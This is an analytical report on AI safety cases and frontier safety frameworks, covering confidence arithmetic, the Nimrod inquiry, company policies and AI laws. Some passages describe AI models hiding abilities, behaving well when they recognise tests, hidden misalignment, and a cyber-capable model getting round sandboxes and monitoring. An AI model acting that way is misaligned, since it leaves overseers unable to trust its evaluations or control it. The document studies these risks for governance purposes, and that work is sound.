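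Adding a safeguard can weaken the safety case even if it makes the system safer. Suppose classifiers alone would keep the risk below the limit, and reviewers are 95% confident that they work. The developer adds monitoring, which would also be enough on its own, and reviewers are 90% confident that it works. Confidence in the case rises to 99.5% if the writer argues that either safeguard is enough, but falls to 85.5% if the writer argues that the system is safe because both work.

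Sometimes the system does need both safeguards, for example when an attacker has two routes and each safeguard blocks only one. The 85.5% confidence is then correct, but without the monitoring it would have been close to zero. Reviewers who see confidence fall after a developer adds a safeguard should therefore ask how confident they could be of meeting the same risk limit without it.

The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness. Barrett and colleagues note that every extra uncertain claim lowers the total, so a developer could improve its score by leaving out a hazard. The method they used, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, lets people correct the result by hand, although such corrections are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend these numbers mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain at the end.

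A piece of evidence can be reliable without proving much. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, therefore multiply confidence in the evidence by how strongly it supports the claim. In their example, engineers are 90% confident in some software tests, which give only 17% support to the claim that the software is correct. They are 50% confident in a proof that would settle the matter. If nothing else supports the claim, confidence in it is

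1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) ≈ 58%

Making the tests perfectly reliable would add about one percentage point. Checking the proof until engineers were 90% confident in it would raise the total to 92%.

All these figures change if the supports aren't independent. Five necessary supports at 95% could give anything from 75% to 95%, and two alternatives at 80% might give no more than 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a method that accounts for how independent and varied the supports are. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) recommends averaging dependent pieces of evidence about the same claim, so that a second report by the same testers doesn't count as a new reason to believe the claim.

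Shared weaknesses can be hard to find in a large case. Hobbs and colleagues wrote a program to look for them in an example train control case with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program found that one engineer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other test reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. The misuse case may have a similar weakness, because it relies on expert judgement in seven places. If the same few experts supply all seven judgements, one wrong belief about how novices behave could undermine much of the argument.

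### What a passing case leaves open

A safety case can show that a package of safeguards is sufficient, but it doesn't by itself show that each safeguard is worth having or that the developer should add nothing more.

The population with varied patience illustrates both gaps. Suppose the limit T is 15. Two safeguards leave 10 units of added harm and three leave none, so both sets meet the limit. If the third safeguard costs 20, a case for all three still passes, even though the third prevents only 10 units of harm. If the third costs 1, a case for only the other two also passes, even though the developer has left out a safeguard that would prevent harm worth ten times its cost. The case by Clymer and colleagues doesn't include costs, so the result doesn't depend on how much computing a classifier needs or how many harmless requests it refuses.

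To find out whether a safeguard is worth having, the developer has to estimate the uplift with and without it and compare the difference with the safeguard's cost. This may require new test attacks on the system without the safeguard, because attackers would look for different weaknesses. The developer should also replace cautious inputs with its best estimates. If experts assume 100 attempts a year when 20 are more likely, every safeguard looks five times as valuable as it is. If the attackers paid to test the system are much more skilled than novices, the safeguards look weaker than they are. Both cautious inputs make sense for checking a risk limit, but they distort a comparison of costs and benefits.

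To show that nothing more is worth adding, the developer needs to list the other measures and combinations it considered and explain why it rejected them. Hawkins builds this test into the top claim by defining "adequately safe" as ALARP, so the claim is false if the pump lacks a reasonably practicable precaution. An AI developer could do the same, as long as it applied the test to the whole system as well as to each hazard. The costs and rejected options could go in a linked document. Hawkins already separates evidence about matters such as staff qualifications from the core risk argument to make that argument easier to follow.

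### The Nimrod inquiry and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss "an accident waiting to happen". The inquiry described the aircraft's safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

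In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticized military safety cases for being long, obscure, routinely written by contractors, and produced with too little input from the people who operated the equipment. He also said that their writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the Nimrod case missed obvious risks. The inquiry recommended short, clear documents written in-house. Putting every safeguard in one document therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will think about them together, especially if the document is too long for readers to notice what is missing.

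Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Hawkins replies that writers should search at every step for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong, and that independent reviewers should then do the same. Barrett and colleagues want some of these reviewers to come from outside the company and have the explicit job of finding flaws.

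A team can't investigate every doubt at once, so Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by how likely they are to be right, how much they matter and how much work they need. In the seven-day example, one doubt is that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might keep the system online. With illustrative numbers, settling the doubt about monitoring raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling the one about managers raises it only to 20%.

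Some engineers gauge confidence by counting the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this count doesn't determine how much confidence should rise. A team that has resolved nine out of ten doubts may still have left the most serious one unresolved.

Another objection is that engineers often write the case after they have finished the design, when they can do little except defend it. Hawkins recommends starting the case along with the design, so that engineers can still change the design if doubts arise. Hobbs and colleagues mention a project in which starting early saved work, though one project is weak evidence that it usually does. Starting early also preserves more choices. Before training, an AI developer can fairly easily decide to filter dangerous material out of the training data, but afterwards it may have to train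 the model again.

### Whether safety cases work

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence that safety cases are worthwhile "poor", although all three work on developing them. Companies publish few examples, controlled comparisons are hard to run, and most of the support comes from interviews and accounts of individual projects. They argue that most safety methods lack good evidence, so safety cases should be judged by whether they do more good than another use of the same money, such as detailed standards for each industry.

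Some of the best evidence comes from *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and Lamé, 2023), which studied 13 safety cases from nine British hospitals and drew on 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders. The cases brought known hazards together in one document and sometimes revealed new ones. Senior leaders valued this but had less confidence in the cases as proof of safety. Some worried that writing a detailed case for one part of the hospital took effort away from urgent problems elsewhere. The study supports using safety cases to find problems more than it supports using them to certify that a system is safe, though the hospital teams often struggled with the analysis and experienced engineers might do better.

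Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the established method. In established practice, engineers start a safety case early in development to explain how their decisions make the system safe, and they maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for release, arguing that tests of a finished model found no unacceptable danger. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine isn't safe to use merely because test planes don't crash. They also object to separate cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, because splitting the argument makes it harder to judge the whole system.

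Much of this applies to the misuse example. Its developer keeps testing after release, but the argument starts with a finished assistant and leaves out whether different training data would have made some safeguards unnecessary. A safety case that seems to cover all safeguards together may therefore cover only those still available at the end of development. In their own outline, Feakins and colleagues argue that the developer controlled each hazard during development, at release and afterwards.

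They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to other industries, so they need to keep those industries' methods. This is a good argument against trusting something just because it is called a safety case. But Habli, who co-wrote the criticism, had already found little evidence that the established methods work, so it is unclear how much safety AI developers lose by departing from them.

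Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both would object to a developer that wrote a persuasive document first and then looked for evidence to support it.

### When one safeguard changes

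AI developers can change their safeguards much faster than reviewers can study a new safety case. The developer in the misuse example retrains its classifiers every day. Clymer and colleagues therefore build rules for handling such changes into the safety case. Attackers keep testing the safeguards after release, and the developer must strengthen them or restrict access before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold T.

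In the example safety case, the developer has one month to respond. A simulation tests this deadline by assuming that somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. The risk then takes three months to reach the limit, because people need time to complete the harmful work, so one month is soon enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

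Larger changes require the developer to reopen part of the argument. Hawkins advises finding the claims and evidence that the change affects directly, then following the consequences up to the top claim. In the misuse case, a new classifier would make the attackers' old results unreliable and change the number of bans, but the estimate of how long it takes to open a new account would still hold. Stricter identity checks would require a new estimate, and perhaps new attacks on the other safeguards, since attackers would be more careful to avoid bans. The developer may have to restrict the assistant until staff finish this work.

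Engineers have proposed ways to make safety cases easier to update. Habli and colleagues describe modular safety cases, which divide the argument into parts that can be revised separately, though it isn't clear how widely companies will adopt them. Modular cases work best when the safeguards have little effect on each other. Hobbs and colleagues propose labeling each piece of evidence with the people and equipment that produced it. If a measuring instrument turns out to be faulty, engineers can then find every claim that relied on it. An AI developer could similarly label classifiers with their training data.

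Buhl and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how much change a safety case can cover. Their sample case allows for some further training and a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. The developer has to write a new case if changes exceed those limits.

Such limits matter because small changes add up. Suppose the residual risk is 70% of the limit, and the developer makes ten changes that each raise it by 4%. Each looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they raise the risk by 48%, to about 104% of the limit. The developer can avoid this by comparing every change with the version that reviewers last approved and retesting all the safeguards together before the estimated total reaches the limit.

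## What AI developers and AI laws ask to be approved

A developer can compare a change with the last approved version only if somebody has approved a whole system. Whether that happens at an AI company depends on its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The leading companies now mostly judge a model with its safeguards in place, although they leave the standard vague. American state laws largely let each company set its own standard.

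### From a list of controls to an argument

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required measures. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic described its plan for the third level, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Four layers would guard against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the answers, and a team that responds to new jailbreaks. Another 17 controls would protect the company's systems and the model's weights, ranging from checks on new hardware to fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

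A list of safety measures can be awkward to check when one measure makes up for weakening another. Some trusted partners, such as safety testers, need the model with looser safeguards, so Anthropic planned to vet them more thoroughly and called the vetting a "compensating control". Someone checking the list line by line would see only that the classifiers had been weakened for these partners. To judge that change fairly, they would have to consider the vetting and the classifiers together.

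Anthropic no longer uses fixed lists for future models because it found that naming specific controls in advance was too rigid. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its systems won't cause particular catastrophes. But it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company has installed a control than whether its argument is strong.

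Anthropic still commits to some specific measures for its current models. For example, its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first version of Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures don't become less robust.

An earlier change to the list shows that the value of one item depends on the others. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its third security level didn't have to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to get an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on almost everything than through theft.

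Suppose the chance of such a jailbreak is 50% and the chance of insider theft is 4%, independently of each other. The chance that at least one happens is 52%, and perfect protection against insiders would lower it only to 50%. If better classifiers cut the chance of a jailbreak to 5%, the combined chance falls to 8.8%, and perfect protection against insiders would lower it to 5%. That protection would then remove 43% of the remaining risk, compared with 4% before. Anthropic's reason may have been sound at the time of the decision, but it weakens as the classifiers improve.

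### Who decides, and by what test

The Anthropic policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) give the final decision to the company's own leaders:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What comes up for approval | A Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones, every three to six months | The safeguards for a model that has reached a capability threshold |
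| Who prepares the decision | In-house experts | A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Main test | Whether the models' benefits justify their risks | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

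The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also analyses a new public model between Risk Reports if it is significantly more capable than the models those reports already cover.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. At the High level, a model that could help with biological weapons needs both security controls and protection against misuse before release. A model with High cyber capability also needs protection against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A model with High self-improvement capability needs only security controls.

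Each approval therefore covers the set of safeguards against one danger. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was similar. Before the company released a model, a governance body had to find the safety case adequate for each critical capability level the model had reached.

Judging one danger at a time can miss problems that the dangers share. OpenAI gives the example of a model with strong cyber skills that could also work for a long time without direction. Such a model might get round the company's sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. A failure of the cyber safeguards would be a common-cause failure for the rest, so the safeguards against biological misuse can't be fully judged without also judging the cyber safeguards.

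OpenAI's definition of severe harm also leaves some harms out. The threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Twenty separate dangers that could each kill 500 people would fall below that threshold, although together they could kill 10,000. OpenAI points out that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but those harms don't trigger the framework's approval rules.

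"Sufficiently minimize" could mean that the safeguards pass once the risk is below some limit, or that OpenAI should keep reducing the risk until further measures are impracticable, as under ALARP. The wording doesn't give a limit or a way to weigh costs. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High standard for misuse "super vague" and couldn't tell how much assurance would be enough.

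The 2025 framework doesn't specify safeguards for Critical capabilities, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what would meet a Critical standard. This became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September.

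OpenAI had by then announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was deciding what a sufficient package would contain while a model that needed one was waiting. A company in that position has an incentive to call a package sufficient because the package can be ready soon.

### When benefits and competitors count

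Anthropic's main test is closer to judging whether to release a model than to judging its safeguards. A model with benefits of 1,000 and an expected harm of 200 would pass, even if another safeguard would cost 5 and avoid 100 of that harm. The test therefore gives the company no reason to add the safeguard. A model's large benefits can hide the lack of a worthwhile safeguard, much as the NRC worried that a rule's large savings could hide a requirement that wasn't worth its cost.

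Competitors now affect the decision because Anthropic's policy rewrite of February 2026 dropped its promise to keep its own risk at an acceptable level whatever other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

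This is the earlier problem of the attacker with two routes, except that a different company controls each route. If only one company adopts a safeguard against misuse, attackers switch to the other's equally capable model. Each company therefore has a reason to refuse the safeguard when they decide separately.

A conditional promise can solve this, and Anthropic has made one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall efforts, and delay its own work until it has done so. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there were four, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

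Anthropic makes a stronger promise for when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close. In that case, it will delay for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The comparison with competitors makes much more sense for misuse than for a model that misbehaves inside the company. Attackers can use a careless competitor's model instead of Anthropic's, but the competitor's carelessness doesn't make sabotage by Anthropic's own model any less harmful, so safeguards against that sabotage keep most of their value whatever other companies do.

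Comparing risks with the industry's total can also make worthwhile measures look trivial. If other companies' models cause 100 units of expected harm and Anthropic's add 10, a safeguard that halves Anthropic's share lowers the total by less than 5%. But it prevents 5 units of harm, so it is worth having if it costs the equivalent of 2. Anthropic has at least made this kind of argument harder to use, because the board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report themselves when the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

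OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

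### Changing one safeguard after approval

Anthropic can withdraw a safeguard without reopening a Risk Report. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the report or to track and disclose "noteworthy" changes, usually in the next report. It also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from "significantly" increasing the risk.

Both words set materiality thresholds, so small changes could add up without anyone mentioning them. The company has a chance to notice them in the next report, when it must reassess the total risk from scratch. But the required review of changes compares current practice only with the previous report, so a slow decline over two years might go unnoticed. Also comparing every report with the same early one would make such a decline easier to see.

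Anthropic also has a rule for adding single measures. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a safeguard that is a significant improvement by itself, and it could adopt the same safeguard at no greater cost or effort, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release. The rule resembles the British use of good practice, though a measure that suits a competitor's system may add little to Anthropic's. It also sets another materiality threshold, because each improvement must be significant by itself.

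In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reads the policy as more a plan of action than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change the text at any time with its board's approval, so he thinks the arrangement depends on trust. That fairly describes most of the policy, but it does bind the company to procedures that outsiders can check, including regular reports and a yearly third-party review of whether the company followed its procedures.

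### How eight claims become one verdict

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company assessed the danger that its own models might work against it. The argument has eight claims, which lead to an overall assessment of the risk:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The expected harm from misalignment the company already knows about is low.
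- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- The expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
- Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some situations.
- They are somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden misalignment that appears everywhere.
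- The company has considered the right threats.
- The risk that somebody deliberately builds in bad behaviour is low.

The safeguards, which belong mainly to the fifth and sixth claims, include monitoring how staff and models use the systems, protecting the weights, testing in closed environments, reviewing code changes, and using classifiers that can block an action. Anthropic judges what the safeguards would achieve together in each situation, then assesses particular pathways to harm before reaching its verdict.

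The value of safeguards depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and the safeguards would stop it 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 0.8%. Better monitoring that raised the 60% to 80% would halve that risk, removing 0.4 percentage points. If the chance of misalignment were really 20%, the same improvement would remove 4 points. A reviewer who is too confident in the model's good behaviour will therefore undervalue monitoring, in this example by a factor of ten.

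Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four kinds of evidence, none of which it considers particularly strong by itself: its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of how they behave. Because each kind supports the claim separately, they can still justify it together if they don't share a weakness.

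One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic itself lists as a limitation, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test could hide abilities and also behave unusually well, which would undermine the first and third claims together. The claim about having considered the right threats matters even more, because a safeguard may do nothing against a threat nobody thought of.

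In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also finds it odd that the main threats Anthropic lists are autonomous misbehaviour, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks and put Astra in its highest category because of them. The two companies' verdicts on "overall risk" therefore cover different harms, so readers can't compare them directly.

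METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the Anthropic report with access to the private version and much other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

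The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

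Anthropic's duties change at the threshold of 2, though the danger is about the same as at 1.97. Above the threshold, an independent expert must review any Risk Report from which Anthropic has removed important information. Anthropic must also carry out several plans, including one to record all critical AI development work and have AI look through the records.

Anthropic plans to use these records to find security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. As with the shared logging system described earlier, each use might not justify the cost on its own.

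On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that readers can't check this because the company hasn't published enough of its forecasts. Earlier judgements also had thin support. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that, for the February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its best model couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers.

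### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring approval of the total risk. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide in advance what makes each systemic risk acceptable. They must then judge each risk and the overall risk, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if these are acceptable. The companies write the criteria themselves, so the Code doesn't set a common limit.

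The judgement must include a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests missing some of its abilities, and people getting round or switching off safeguards.

The same margin is more cautious when a company applies it to each safeguard than when it applies it to the combined miss rate. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, so that together they would miss 0.1% if their misses were independent. Doubling the combined rate gives 0.2%, while doubling each safeguard's rate gives 0.8% (20% × 20% × 20%). But if a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause, the three together miss about 2.1%, which is more than either margin allows for. A margin on the combined rate should therefore include an estimate of how often the safeguards fail together.

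California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which a developer can't release a model. If the developer's framework requires a judgement on total risk, the law in effect requires one too, but if the framework contains only a list of controls, following the list may be enough. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

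The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To apply that ban, someone would have had to consider the model and all its safeguards together. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's law, with a duty to publish a framework and follow it.

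Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit can show that a company did what it promised, which is valuable when the promises began as voluntary ones. But an auditor who checks only compliance could pass a company whose safeguards are all in place but are too weak together.

The laws and the company policies draw on each other. GovAI notes that the rules in California, New York and Europe built on the company frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Readers may therefore need to read two of a company's documents together to know what it has to approve.

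Requiring companies to follow their safety frameworks is less useful when the frameworks are weak. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its 65 criteria, drawn largely from other dangerous industries, covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

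One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Without one, board members can agree that a package is sufficient while having very different levels of risk in mind. The grades measure what companies wrote, not how safe their systems were, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that goes further. It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and limits on how fast AI improves itself and on the pace of development. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found its risks unacceptable. The developer would then no longer make the final judgement on the whole package.

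### Whether companies refuse safeguards one by one

None of these rules requires a company to explain every safety proposal it rejected. Most of what is known about such decisions comes from former employees, leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own statements.

OpenAI provides the best-documented case of something like piecemeal refusal. In July 2023 the company promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that leaders had repeatedly turned down the research team's requests for processors and that the team never came close to getting the promised share. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

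OpenAI had approved a total amount of computing power and then, if Fortune's sources were right, refused many of the separate requests that would have added up to it. Each refusal could have had a good reason, such as a product launch that week. But the case concerns research, not safeguards for a particular model, and it doesn't show what the refused computing power would have achieved.

The refusals at OpenAI and Meta described at the beginning do concern actual safeguards. But the theory of piecemeal refusal predicts that the refused measure would fail a cost-benefit test alone and pass as part of a package, and neither account shows this. The executives may have made a bad decision about a measure that was worth having by itself.

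Companies have also dropped promises in cases where there is no evidence that cost was the reason. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025 without having published the full definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. The original promise had also included tests to warn that a model was getting close to that level.

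Anthropic says it publishes safety goals partly to force progress on work that would otherwise be hard to "appropriately prioritize and resource". Such work needs several departments to cooperate, sometimes requires sacrifices, and can conflict with immediate commercial aims. This is evidence that safety proposals have trouble competing for staff and money, and Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the problem. It doesn't show how many good proposals fail.

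The company has also given an example of the opposite error. Its first policy required thorough tests of its models every three months. Anthropic found that this kept teams running tests when they could have been making the tests more comprehensive and improving their methods, so it changed the interval to six months. A critic might suspect that the company just wanted to test less, and the one late round it admitted to was only three days late. Still, the episode shows that safety measures compete for staff time with each other as well as with product work.

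Recent delays are evidence that companies sometimes accept expensive safety measures. OpenAI stopped work on some training runs in August 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said staff couldn't proceed until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. But OpenAI acted after a serious incident, when the danger of weak safeguards was unusually easy to see.

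In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay didn't follow an incident. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

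Many measures also share a delay like this. Six weeks may be too long for any single project but worthwhile for all of them together, so a company that asked each team whether its own project justified it might never have stopped.

The same bundle can hide weak measures. The number of problems fixed doesn't show how many an attacker could have used, or whether a shorter delay would have been enough for the important ones. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The value of the 14-day wait depends on what staff can check in that time and what else is in place to act on the results.

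Researchers who write about safety teams with small budgets, such as those at Redwood Research, plausibly describe how good measures could be rejected, but they are reasoning from incentives and haven't counted actual decisions. Testing their account would require a list of refused proposals, the reasons for refusing them, and an estimate of what they would have achieved together. Anthropic's Risk Reports must describe the safeguards in place and any published safety goals the company missed. They don't have to list the measures its managers considered and rejected, which British inspectors would expect to see.
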